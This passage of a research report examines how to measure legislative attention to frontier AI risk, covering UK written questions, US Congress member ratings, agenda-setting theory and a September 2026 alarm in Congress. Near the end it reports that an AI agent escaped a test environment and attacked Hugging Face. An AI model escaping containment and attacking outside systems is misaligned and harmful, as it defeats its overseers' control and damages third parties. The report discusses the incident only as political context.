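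The Hansard Society's half-yearly figures for the Commons show how far growth in the total number of questions can distort a raw count of AI questions. The last two columns are hypothetical and assume that exactly 1% of questions were about AI throughout.

| Period | Written questions | Sitting days | Questions per sitting day | AI questions at 1% | AI questions per sitting day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
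| July–December 2024 | 21,858 | 69 | 317 | 219 | 3.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 42,803 | 95 | 451 | 428 | 4.5 |
| July–December 2025 | 38,037 | 63 | 604 | 380 | 6.0 |

The number of AI questions per sitting day almost doubles over the whole period, while their share stays constant. The raw count nearly doubles and then falls by 11%, which might look like a surge of concern that faded.

Using AI's share of questions assumes that the extra questions are spread across subjects in the same way as the old ones. If the extra questions had been concentrated on hospitals, AI's share would have fallen even if members were just as interested in it. Department totals suggest the assumption is roughly true. Questions to the health and education departments each rose 97%, those to the Home Office 92% and those to the housing department 101%.

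Prolific members can still distort a share of questions. By the autumn of 2025, one MP had submitted 2,866 questions that year, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence with the Table Office relating to Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026). Counting the MPs who asked at least one question about AI is a useful check, because each MP can add only one to the total. The natural denominator for the second half of 2025 would be the 524 MPs who submitted at least one written question on any subject.

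### Did AI tools cause it?

Commons clerks blamed AI for the rise in questions, according to The Spectator Australia's *Parliament's artificial scrutiny* (2026). This is plausible because chatbots can turn a rough idea into several questions in seconds. The best evidence for it is that the increase was broad. The Hansard Society found that the ten busiest MPs had almost the same share of questions in the first and second halves of 2025, while the number submitted by the median MP also grew. AI can also easily draft early day motions, which are short statements that MPs publish and invite others to sign. These rose to 15.3 per sitting day in late 2025, compared with an average of 8.5 in 2010–24.

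The timing fits less well, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 but written questions only rose above their long-run average in October 2024, three months after a general election that brought in many new MPs. The new members may have been keener to ask written questions, or more willing to use chatbots. Better AI tools may also have arrived around then. The figures cannot separate these explanations, and nobody has measured how many questions a chatbot helped to write.

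The closest study, *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, looked at other documents. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on texts from 2014–20 and on versions of them written by language models, then ran it on more recent British written statements, which ministers issue, and Swedish motions, which members use to propose changes. It either judged each document as a whole or flagged it if at least one paragraph looked machine-written.

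| | Whole document flagged | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| UK, 2025 | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| UK, January–April 2026 | 2.1% | 15.5% |
| Sweden, 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| Sweden, 2025–26 | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The rates for 2021 and 2021–22 are false positives, since those texts predate ChatGPT. None of the documents disclosed AI use. Members and ministers seem to be using AI more, but the sharpest British increase came in 2026, after written questions had surged. The result also applies to ministers' statements, not to MPs' questions. The same classifier would be hard to run on questions, because most are only a sentence or two long. Suvanto and colleagues excluded paragraphs of fewer than 30 words because short texts are harder to classify.

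Officials may use AI to draft the answers too. The government said in April 2025 that staff had access to such tools and that policy officials checked every reply (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2025). A researcher who searches questions and answers together could therefore find standard phrases such as "frontier AI" that neither the member nor the minister chose.

In May 2026 the Commons began using AI to find repeated questions. According to Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026), the software lists earlier questions that are at least 80% similar to a new one, and clerks decide whether the new one breaks the rule against repetition. The clerks told the Procedure Committee that one MP had submitted 16 questions in a day, seven of which duplicated that MP's earlier questions. A Conservative source complained to The Spectator that the government was using AI to avoid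 scrutiny, though the clerks work for the House, not the government.

The software creates a break in the series in May 2026. Before then, if 20 MPs each submitted a similar question about superintelligence, clerks might have missed the overlap and published all 20. They are now more likely to notice it and publish fewer, so a fall in AI questions after that date could reflect better detection of duplicates. The planned cap on recess questions would create another break. According to Self, it would have limited each MP to 70 questions over the summer of 2026, when seven MPs averaged more than 460 each.

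The House of Commons Procedure Committee accepts AI as a drafting aid as long as MPs take full responsibility for their questions, so machine drafting is likely to continue. Researchers can still use written questions to see which members are interested in frontier AI risk and what they ask. Oral questions are a safer measure of trends after 2024, because AI tools can't increase the fixed number of slots.

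### Other parliaments

The widest study of recent debates, by Chueri and Törnberg, covers 33 parliaments, including those of Germany, Ireland, Spain, Canada, Australia, Japan and four Nordic countries. The share of speeches that their dictionaries flagged for AI, automation or algorithms rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026. Among the flagged speeches, the share about work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%.

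Speeches about AI and work accounted for about 60% of the growth in the share of speeches flagged. They rose from about 0.19% of all speeches to 0.57%, while the remaining flagged speeches rose from 0.87% to 1.13%, bringing the total from 1.06% to 1.70%. The remaining 1.13% presumably includes speeches about frontier AI risk, along with those about deepfakes, copyright and the use of AI by public bodies, and any false positives. A few speeches may also have covered both severe risks and jobs. Even so, most of the increase did not reflect growing concern about loss of control.

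Speeches on AI and work differed between countries mainly in tone. Members in Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy tended to describe AI as a threat to workers, while those in Germany, Canada, Taiwan and the United States mostly described it as an opportunity. Radical-left parties were the most worried, and governing parties were more optimistic than the opposition. The parties differed little in how much they talked about the subject. It isn't known whether these patterns hold for frontier AI risk. In the Lords debates, Conservative, Labour, Liberal Democrat and unaffiliated peers all warned about superintelligence, which does not match the left–right pattern in speeches on work.

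Chueri and Törnberg collected speeches only from the main chamber of the lower house. That makes the countries easier to compare, but it excludes all four Lords exchanges and the Joint Committee's evidence. Their data also ended before the Commons exchange of 20 May, so the Westminster Hall debate is the only British item described above that could be in the data. Other countries with active upper houses or committees may have similar gaps, so the study could understate attention to frontier AI risk where members raise it mainly outside the lower house's main chamber.

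The study also starts after ChatGPT came out, so it has no earlier baseline. ParlaMint, a collection of parliamentary transcripts from 29 European countries and regions, could supply one. According to *Affective Polarization across European Parliaments* (2025), version 4.0 mostly covers 2015 to mid-2022 and contains between 9 and 125 million words per parliament. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues built their dataset on ParlaMint, adding the speaker's party and the tone of each speech.

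Because the full text is searchable, a researcher could apply the same dictionary of search terms to ParlaMint for 2015–22 and to newer transcripts for later years, to measure how much ChatGPT changed the amount of debate. The two sets would have to cover the same chambers, and mentions of frontier AI risk would probably be very rare in the earlier one.

Scarff, in *Parliamentary Responses to Artificial Intelligence*, offers some evidence on that point. This review for the Scottish Parliament's Futures Forum, which draws on material up to about 2022, searched parliaments' websites for bills, committees and debates on AI. The main concern almost everywhere was the economy and jobs:

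- In Ireland, members asked ministers about AI in farming, schools and policing.
- In Canada, committees discussed AI's economic benefits and possible bias in a system for handling study permits.
- Finland's Committee for the Future, a permanent committee on long-term issues, held a hearing on the opportunities and threats of AI.
- In Australia, the government did most of the work on AI, and parliament did little.
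- The European Parliament set up a special committee on AI in 2020, which produced 11 working papers on subjects such as democracy, bias, health and employment.

None of Scarff's examples concerns loss of control over AI. Scarff chose most of the parliaments because they work in English, and gives only illustrative examples, so the review cannot show that nobody raised the subject. It does suggest that very few mentions of "artificial intelligence" before 2022 concerned frontier AI risk, even where the counts are high.

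The yearly number of motions in the Swedish parliament rose by about a third after mid-2021, so a count of Swedish motions on AI would need the same correction as a count of British written questions. Suvanto and colleagues downloaded 30,077 motions from the seven parliamentary years up to mid-2021, or about 4,300 a year. They found 28,519 from the next five years. The last of those years was incomplete, so the average was at least 5,700 a year.

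Nobody appears to have published a count of debate on frontier AI risk in the European Parliament or South Korea's National Assembly, and Chueri and Törnberg cover neither. The gap is more surprising for the European Parliament, which passed the EU's AI Act. Its members work in many languages, but multilingual dictionaries and language models can now handle them.

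## Rating what individual legislators say

Counts of speeches, questions and witnesses are a poor guide to how many members care about a subject, because a few active members can produce most of the records. Some researchers therefore rate legislators individually, collecting each one's public statements on AI and scoring them against a rubric (written rules for what earns each score). They then compare the scores by party, chamber or date.

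These ratings draw on posts, interviews and press releases as well as official records. A post on X takes up none of a legislature's limited time, so a high rating is evidence that a member has expressed concern, which is not quite the same as legislative attention. The main ratings all cover the US Congress and date from 2026.

### Roe's three scales

In January 2026 Zephaniah Roe published *What Washington Says About AGI*, a rating of every member of Congress. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the results on three scales: how seriously the member takes AGI, how much they worry about a risk to all of humanity, and how far competition with China drives their views. Roe plotted the scores against ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that tracks Congress. Rerunning everything would cost about $300.

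GPT-4o assigns a probability to each possible answer, and Roe averaged the answers using those probabilities as weights. If the model gave 60% to a score of 90 and 40% to a score of 30, the member got 66. Averaging makes the scores less jumpy, but a 66 can mean either that the statement was moderate or that the model split its probability between two readings of it. Roe called the scores noisy and spot-checked only some of them.

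Roe found about 20 members who took AGI seriously, with no visible split by ideology. The published list has 21 names, and Roe also notes whether each member worries about safety.

| | Listed as taking AGI seriously | Worried about safety | Partly or possibly worried | Not clearly worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Republicans | 10 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Independent (Bernie Sanders) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

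The parties have similar figures in the first column but very different ones in the second. Most of the Republicans who showed no clear worry about safety wanted the United States to win a race with China. Results across Congress were similar on the scale for risk to humanity, where most of the highest scorers were Democrats, although Roe thought the plot as a whole looked mostly like noise.

The threshold for taking AGI seriously was uneven. Eric Burlison, a Republican, made the list for saying that AI would probably be among the century's most consequential technological changes, though the remark did not mention AGI. Dusty Johnson, another Republican, did not make it, although Transformer reported him saying at the June 2025 hearing on China that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Either the search missed that remark or GPT-4o gave it a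 low score.

Roe also noticed that moderates seemed less worried than members at either end of the spectrum, but drew no strong conclusion from this. A reader of the post suggested that the plot could give this impression because Congress has few moderates. Even if they worried at the same rate as everyone else, hardly any would appear at the top of the plot.

### Members with no statements

Claude found no substantial quotations on AI for 151 of the 535 members of Congress (28%), and Roe left those members out of the plots. Assumptions about them therefore matter a great deal.

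If none of the 151 members without quotations took AGI seriously, the total would stay at 21, or 4% of Congress. If they did so at the same rate as the 384 members with quotations, it would be about 29. If all of them did, it would be 172, or 32%. The true figure is probably near the bottom of that range, because members with strong views on AGI tend to say so where a search can find it. But the data don't rule out a higher figure.

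Legislators may appear silent because they are indifferent or because the search missed their statements. Roe accepted a reader's suggestion that a tool with access to posts on X might have done better. Some legislators also have more opportunities to speak on the subject. Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda and Moran, three of the 21, had all questioned witnesses at the hearing on China, and Roe warned that Tokuda's rating relied on very few statements. A member of the agriculture committee with the same views might never have had an occasion to voice them.

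Members may also keep quiet on purpose. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that a staffer for Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, built a program that read posts by lawmakers and journalists and drafted lines for Jeffries. In September 2026 it advised against echoing a former Anthropic researcher's warnings, given the company's donations to Democrats. Jeffries's office said that he had not known about the program and never used its material. A member who followed such advice would be silent for reasons other than indifference.

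A fixed collection of texts helps to tell these cases apart. Suppose a researcher has *n* texts from a member, and none of them mentions AI. If the texts are a fair sample, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the share of that member's output on AI is roughly

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

If none of a member's 3,000 texts mentions frontier AI risk, the upper limit on how often they raise it is 0.1%, which is strong evidence of low interest. With only 30 texts the limit is about 10%, so the researcher learns very little. An open web search cannot support this calculation because it doesn't show how much the member said on other subjects.

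How a rating treats silence also affects its results. Roe excluded members with no quotations on AI, but the China scale gave a 0 to any member who discussed AI without mentioning China, so it treated silence on China as a position. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) describes a cleaner approach devised by Le Mens and Gallego (2025). A language model scores each tweet or sentence separately, or marks it "NA" if it has no relevant content, and the researcher averages the remaining scores.

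OpenPolicy AI is a website that rates all 100 senators. Claude classifies their votes, sponsored bills and statements, and a fixed formula turns these classifications into a score with a confidence level. On the site's *All Politicians* list, eight senators, including Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Tina Smith, have the same score of 30% at 26% confidence. The identical figures look like a default for missing evidence, which would make silent senators appear hostile.

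Another 34 senators share a score of 80%, from Sanders to the conservative Republican Tommy Tuberville, perhaps because one lopsided vote dominates their records. The evidence can be thin. Georgia Democrat Jon Ossoff's 80% for "Robustness, Security & Safety" is based on one statement. Even with more evidence, the scores would be a weak measure of concern about frontier AI risk, because the site's formula measures agreement with five general principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The principles cover matters such as fairness and rural access.

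### Mathur's party divide

In mid-2026 Anusha Mathur, an editor at the Washington news site NOTUS, used bills and statements to classify members of Congress as generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed. She probably classified sponsors of the GUARDRAILS Act, which would preserve state rules on AI, as critical and members who argued for faster building permits for AI infrastructure as positive.

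Mathur found enough material to rate 256 members, listed as 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents, although those figures add up to 255. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15% of either party held the view more common in the other.

The divide is wide among the members Mathur sorted, but they make up less than half of Congress. Based on the seats each party won in 2024, Mathur sorted about 52% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans. About 80 Democrats were critical and about 82 Republicans were positive, roughly three in ten members of each party. The other members of each party were mixed, took another view or had no rating.

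Mathur classified 128 fewer members than Claude had found quotations for about five months earlier, even though Mathur also counted bills. Members did not become quieter in the meantime. Pearl (2026) reported in *Report on Candidates for Office Finds AI Is More Talked-About Than Racism* that by August AI and data centres were a major issue in 40% of US races. Much of the apparent silence must therefore depend on how hard someone searches and how much evidence they require.

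Unlike Roe, Mathur emailed every member to ask if their label was right, interviewed the ten who agreed to talk and received statements from 38 more. About a dozen Democrats then moved out of "critical". The emails therefore lowered the critical share of Democrats by about nine percentage points, from nearly 70% to nearly 60%. Only one Republican office asked for a change, from "mixed" to "very positive".

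Dave Min, a California Democrat, was one of those who moved. He had told a roundtable, "I fear that we're going to have a revolution on our hands", but sent Mathur a statement that praised innovation before mentioning safety and jobs. Asking members catches mistakes, but it also lets communications staff replace an unguarded remark with a careful one. A researcher measuring expressed concern should keep the original remark and record the reply separately.

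### Why the two ratings disagree about party

Roe and Mathur disagree mostly because they asked different questions. Roe's first scale measures whether a member takes AGI seriously, which a member can do out of fear or out of a wish to reach it before China does. Mathur asked whether members like AI and want rules for it. The parties can therefore be equally interested in AI but want opposite things from it.

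In the speeches on AI and work that Chueri and Törnberg studied, parties also gave the subject similar attention but took different views. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view presented AI as a threat to work. Speeches about threats mostly called for regulation, while those about opportunities mostly called for investment. Roe's scale for risk to humanity is closer to Mathur's question, and Roe also found more Democrats at the top of that scale.

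Mathur's categories also include much that is unrelated to frontier AI risk. Mathur's example of a critical statement is Ron Wyden's warning about privacy, and one of the Democrats interviewed talked about the cost of data centres. Bills may widen the divide further, since members often sponsor them with colleagues from their own party. A Republican who wants more data centres and also fears loss of control would count as positive or mixed, and the data would not record the fear.

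Timing probably matters less. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told Mathur that the president's hands-off approach at the start of the term had set back work in Congress. That term began a year before Roe's rating. Roe also judged the plots by eye, without reporting a correlation, so a modest party difference could have gone unnoticed.

Events in the autumn fit both accounts. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that after the September alarm about extinction, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal together pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Eight days later, *'I'm not buying it'* (Raw Story, 2026) described Republicans who dismissed the warnings. These Republicans tended to trust the technology and distrust the largest AI companies, so a single label of "positive" or "critical" cannot describe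 their views.

### From about 20 members to 162

On 19 November 2026, Oz Amram introduced a new tracker in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* Amram (2026) counted 42 senators and 120 representatives in the next Congress whose statements earn an A or a B for taking catastrophic risk seriously. That is about eight times the number on Roe's list from ten months earlier. Concern may well have grown, but we can't tell by how much from comparing these two counts.

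Roe lists members who take AGI seriously, including at least six with no clear worry about safety. Amram lists members who take catastrophic risk seriously, whether or not they mention AGI. The closest match in Roe's notes is the 10 members who were worried about safety, or 14 with the partial cases, but Roe did not grade the rest of Congress on that worry. Amram also counts members whose statements are too mild for an A. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has a B, while Chris Van Hollen, who has said that frontier models "pose risks for all of humanity today", has an A.

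Amram's tracker had more statements to draw on, because it includes posts from X and members had said much more about AI by November. Amram also rated a different group, the Congress that will sit from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Democrats already outnumbered Republicans among worried members in January 2026, so replacing some Republicans with Democrats would raise the total even if no individual changed their mind.

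The count is also cumulative. Members who "have made statements" stay on the list after they stop making them. Dan Crenshaw, for example, is on Roe's list because of a 2023 podcast. The total grows even if the rate of new statements is flat, so it is a bad measure of current attention.

Missing data alone could in theory explain the gap, since the upper limit for Roe's figure, 172, is above Amram's 162. But that limit assumes every silent member took AGI seriously, which is not credible. Still, the two totals leave the size of the change very uncertain.

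Comparisons between chambers are a little more reliable because each researcher used the same method for both. Roe listed 7% of senators and 3% of representatives, and Amram's figures are 42% and 28%. Senators may be more worried, or they may give more interviews and have larger press offices. Amram checked Claude's grades for almost every senator but could not check the House as thoroughly, which could also affect the gap.

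### What a repeatable rating would need

The simplest improvement would be to grade old statements with the new rubric. Amram could run the same search for the members who sat in January 2026, keep only statements made by then, and grade them the same way as the November statements. Any difference between the two dates would then come from the members rather than from a change in method. Amram could check the search against the quotations that Claude collected, which Roe published.

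Fixed sources would help more. *You Have the Floor* (Bochenek and Williams, 2025) splits the Congressional Record into one file per speaker, labeled with party and state. *Measuring Partisanship and Representation* (2025) covers members' communications from 2009 to 2022, including 4.7 million tweets, 2.4 million Facebook posts and 184,000 newsletters. Repeated measurement on this scale is feasible, and even the Jeffries staffer's program processed 114,647 posts in about six weeks.

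Each statement needs a date, so that a researcher can count the members who raised frontier AI risk in a given half-year and see whether the number rose or fell. Separating returning members from newcomers is just as important. Suppose 60 members express concern in one Congress and 90 in the next. If the number among members who served in both rose from 52 to 66, they account for 14 of the 30 additional members. The other 16 come from the election, because 24 newcomers are concerned and only 8 of the members they replaced were.

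Scoring should use many narrow questions rather than one overall impression. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) applies this "ask-and-average" approach to party manifestos, sentence by sentence. For frontier AI risk, the questions might be whether a sentence mentions loss of control, whether it mentions biological or cyber attacks, and whether the speaker endorses the concern. This would help with remarks like Krishnamoorthi's at the June 2025 hearing. In the transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025), the *Matrix* clip leads straight into a warning about China dominating AGI, so one passage is relevant to all three of Roe's scales.

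A single run of the model is not enough either. In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026), 22 models scored every text five times because their answers varied even on settings meant to keep them the same. The spread between runs would show which members are too close to a grade boundary to grade confidently.

Two people should also grade the same sample independently (double-coding). For *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches*, a human coder graded a random sample of texts using the same written prompt as the model, which included an example sentence for most points on the scale. A second human coder would show how much of any disagreement comes from the rubric, which matters when the difference between a B and a C determines whether a senator is counted.

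Coders may be grading words written by staff or AI rather than by the legislator. Decker found that AI-written speeches in Congress refer less often to specific bills and are less specific overall, but found no effect on policy positions. A rubric that rewards precise language could therefore give lower scores to members whose staff draft with AI, and newer members use AI more.

None of the trackers is known to combine a fixed rubric, repeated dates and human double-coding.

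| Rating | Dates | What it rates | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe | January 2026 | AGI, risk to humanity, China | Spot checks of scores and quotations |
| Mathur | Mid-2026 | Critical, positive or mixed on AI | One person sorted members, who could object |
| Amram | Weekly from November 2026 | Catastrophic risk, plus four safety topics | One person, mainly for senators |
| DConAI | Shows support over time | A wider range of AI topics | Less than Amram's, by Amram's account |

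DConAI, which started shortly before Amram's tracker, already charts changes over time, and Amram has proposed merging the two. Amram's weekly updates could also become a time series if the rubric and sources stay the same and old versions remain available. But that series would start in November 2026, so it would have no baseline from before the September alarm, the event most people would want to measure.

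## What makes attention rise suddenly

In September 2026, warnings that AI could cause human extinction moved up the agenda of the US Congress within days. Political scientists studied such jumps long before AI, and their explanations imply different patterns of attention over time.

### Four accounts of agenda change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whose count of hearings led to the Comparative Agendas Project, argue that most issues usually stay with a small group of officials, interest groups and specialist committees who share one view of the issue. During these periods, attention barely changes for years. It jumps when outsiders present the issue in a new way or take it to a committee that had not handled it, because members and journalists respond to one another's interest as well as to the problem. New committees and groups then keep attention higher than before. Baumgartner and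 Jones call this pattern punctuated equilibrium.

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs described how the public discovers a problem, becomes alarmed, learns what it would cost to solve, and grows discouraged or bored until another problem takes its place. Downs expected attention to fall but stay somewhat above its earlier level, because the agencies and programmes set up during the alarm would keep working.

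Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) follows the congressional agenda after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, rare event that harms a particular place or group, or points to greater harm to come, and that policymakers and the public learn of at about the same time. Attention should rise immediately after such an event, and rise more where organised groups are ready to use it.

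John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why the same kind of event can matter in one year but not another. Problems, proposals and political conditions each develop at their own pace. Attention to an issue rises suddenly when all three are favourable at once, and advocates with a proposal ready can then present it as a solution to the problem. An accident may change little if nobody has a bill ready or the chamber's leaders are hostile.

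### How to test for a jump

An event study compares attention just before and after a dated event. Suppose MPs ask an average of 10 questions a week about AI over 20 ordinary weeks, with a standard deviation of 4, and ask 25 in the week after an accident. The excess is 15 questions, or 3.75 standard deviations. The researcher repeats the calculation for weeks without an accident. If 3 of 50 such weeks have a jump at least as large, a jump of that size would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

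Researchers should list the events that might raise attention before looking at the data. If they start from the spikes and search the news around each one, they will almost always find something that might explain it. They should also keep events that drew no reaction on the list, or every kind of event will seem to raise attention.

An interrupted time series uses a longer run of data and separates a jump from a trend that was already under way:

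$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t - T) D_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here *Y* is the attention share in month *t*, *T* is the month of the event, and *D* is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The coefficient β₁ is the trend before the event, β₂ is the immediate jump, and β₃ is the change in the trend after the event. The error term ε is everything the model leaves out.

Suppose 0.5% of speeches concern AI at the start and the share grows by 0.02 percentage points a month. In month 24 an event raises the share by 1.5 points, from 0.98% to 2.48%. The event also lowers the monthly trend by 0.1 points, so the share then falls by 0.08 points a month. The share is 1.52% a year after the event, compared with 1.22% if the event had not happened, and the effect is gone after 15 months.

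| Account | Immediate jump (β₂) | Change in trend (β₃) |
|---|---|---|
| Baumgartner and Jones | Large | Near zero, so the new level lasts |
| Downs | Large | Negative, until attention settles a little above its old level |
| Birkland | Large, right after a sudden harmful event | Depends on whether groups keep using the event |
| Kingdon | Large only if a proposal and favourable politics are already in place | Negative once conditions change |
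| Steady growth with no sudden cause | Zero | Zero |

Attention is similar in neighbouring months, so standard errors that treat the months as independent are too small. The estimate of β₂ would also include the effect of any other event in the same month. Researchers usually guard against this with a comparison series that the event being studied should not have affected, such as attention to AI in another country or to another technology in the same parliament.

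A lead–lag test asks whether news coverage helps to predict legislative attention. The researcher regresses attention in week *t* on attention in earlier weeks and on news coverage (*N*) in earlier weeks:

$$L_t = a + \sum_{i=1}^{p} b_i L_{t-i} + \sum_{i=1}^{p} c_i N_{t-i} + u_t$$

If the *c* coefficients differ from zero, past news helps predict legislative attention beyond what past attention predicts. Swapping *L* and *N* tests whether past attention helps predict news. The test can still mislead. A US House chair normally announces a hearing a week ahead, so newspapers may cover it before it happens, and the coverage would seem to have caused the hearing. A new product could also prompt both the coverage and the hearing.

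### The jump of 2023

Stanford HAI counted 18 witnesses at AI-related hearings in Congress in 2022 and 131 in 2023, a rise of 628%. Around the turn of the year, OpenAI released ChatGPT (30 November 2022) and a new Congress met (3 January 2023), with Republicans taking over the House majority from Democrats.

A regression on yearly data could not separate the effects of ChatGPT and the change of majority, because the "after" variables for the two events would be identical in every year. Monthly data would help very little, because only five weeks separate the events and Congress holds few hearings in December.

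Comparisons across chambers and countries are more informative. The House also changed hands in January 2019, but Stanford HAI dates the acceleration in witnesses to after 2022, so a new majority alone does not seem to cause such a jump. The Senate stayed under Democratic control in 2023, yet one Senate subcommittee heard 21 witnesses at its six "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024, more than both chambers together had heard on AI in 2022.

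Under the AI Index's older counting rule, the British Parliament had 405 mentions of AI in 2023, up from an average of about 156 a year from 2016 to 2022. Britain had no general election between December 2019 and July 2024, but its government hosted an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, which probably added to the 2023 total.

The release of ChatGPT is therefore the best explanation for the rise in attention to AI in general, though almost all the evidence for this is timing. The main exception is that the chair of the House science committee mentioned ChatGPT when opening a hearing in June 2023. Neither series shows how much of the rise concerned frontier AI risk.

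### China, elections, government action and lobbying

American lawmakers worried about competition with China throughout this period, so that worry alone cannot explain a jump in attention in a particular month. It can, however, create a place to discuss an issue. The June 2025 hearing at which members discussed superintelligence took place because the House has a committee on competition with China. Competition also gives members a reason to hold back from regulating AI. In July 2026, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) publicised an interview in which Lieu, a California Democrat, told Congress to balance guardrails against innovation in the race with China.

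The evidence on government action is better, because committees sometimes name the action in a hearing's title. In March 2024 the House Oversight Committee held a hearing called "White House Overreach on AI", a week before the White House issued its final guidance on federal agencies' use of AI. According to Just Security's *House Meeting on White House AI Overreach Highlights Congressional Inaction*, members criticised the president's actions and talked about competing with Chinese investment. The hearing counts as attention to AI, but members used it largely to complain about regulation.

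Government initiatives do not always make attention rise suddenly. The White House sent Congress a blueprint for federal AI legislation in March 2026, and six lawmakers from both parties introduced a proposal in June. Boudreaux (2026), in *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework*, reported in August that leaders of both parties had responded coolly to the June proposal and that no federal framework had left committee in either chamber.

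Elections change who sets the agenda and take members away from the legislature for weeks. The evidence that elections raise attention to AI is based only on timing.

Lobbying does not even clearly coincide with rises in attention. Industry's share of witnesses rose in 2025, but committees heard fewer witnesses on AI than in 2023. Companies may influence what hearings are about, as Leach argues, without making them more frequent. Much lobbying also happens in private meetings that leave no transcript.

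Insider warnings, campaign groups and incidents are easier to study, because some members have named them as reasons for speaking.

### The September 2026 alarm in Congress

Several members were already worried before September. In the July interview, Lieu said he was "still freaked out by AI". A bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act was before Congress by 30 July, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). But congressional leaders had not settled on a plan.

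On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon posted on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology could "kill us all" before the end of the decade. Coxon had left the AI company Anthropic after four months and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that developers believe AI could cause human extinction. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

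By Friday 11 September, dozens of members had called for urgent action, most of them Democrats. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, lists some very different responses:

- Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI.
- Lieu promoted the kill switch bill, which would require developers to build in a way for people to shut an AI system down.
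- Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar said they would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
- Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, an idea that Lieu had already raised privately with party leaders.
- Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had introduced the kill switch bill with Lieu, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for careful policymaking.

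One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", but still supported a select committee because it would save other members' staff from having to learn about AI. Support for a proposal is therefore not reliable evidence that a member shares the fear behind it.

On the same Friday, Speaker Mike Johnson received a letter asking him to cancel the coming House recess (Solender, *Scoop*, 2026). Some House Democrats wanted him to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026).

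Company leaders kept the subject in the news over the weekend. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours. On Sunday Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". On Monday 14 September Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on tests of frontier AI, China's access to chips and AI-enabled cyberattacks. President Trump posted that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) also reported that senators had begun to look into existential risk and were working on a bipartisan bill, but had not published its text.

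The House then had four working days left before the November elections, and it did not add more. By 18 September, ten days after Coxon's post, its members had gone home early until after the elections, according to McDaniel (2026), *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI, the House went home early*.

The alarm began on an exact date, but it is unclear when it ended. Members were still talking about the subject after the first week, as Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their Senate bill and other Republicans dismissed the warnings. Amram's list of concerned members is cumulative, so it does not show whether they had stopped talking about it.

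Members acted mostly through posts, letters and interviews in those ten days, so a count of hearings or floor speeches would miss most of what they did. It might also be misleading about the decline. If a researcher fits an interrupted time series to monthly House hearings, the count falls close to zero in October because members are away campaigning. β₃ then turns sharply negative, and the result looks like the boredom that Downs described. A fair test would use attention share and leave out weeks when the House did not meet.

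Kingdon's account fits the first ten days best. The warning made the problem more prominent, and a kill switch bill was ready, but the House leadership was opposed and little time was left on the calendar. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to make AI a priority, and several Democrats described it as a task for 2027.

Any rise in hearings in 2027 will be as hard to interpret as the rise of 2023. Democrats will take over both chambers in January, four months after the alarm, so annual counts will again combine the effects of both events. Recording members' stated reasons for calling each hearing would help. If a chair cites Coxon's warning, that is evidence that the warning helped prompt the hearing, which can't be inferred from the date alone.

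It is also unclear why this warning had such an effect. The News International points out that Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever had given similar warnings earlier. A researcher who studied only Coxon's post would conclude that insiders' warnings move Congress, when all four cases together might suggest that they usually don't.

Members may have reacted to Coxon partly because of an earlier incident. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. This meets Birkland's definition better than a resignation does, because it caused actual harm. Yet Baroness Berger, the Labour peer, complained to Ahmed about how far down the news she had to scroll to find it. The huge audience for the post may instead have been enough on its own, and the timing is consistent with both explanations.

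### Campaigners and the House of Lords

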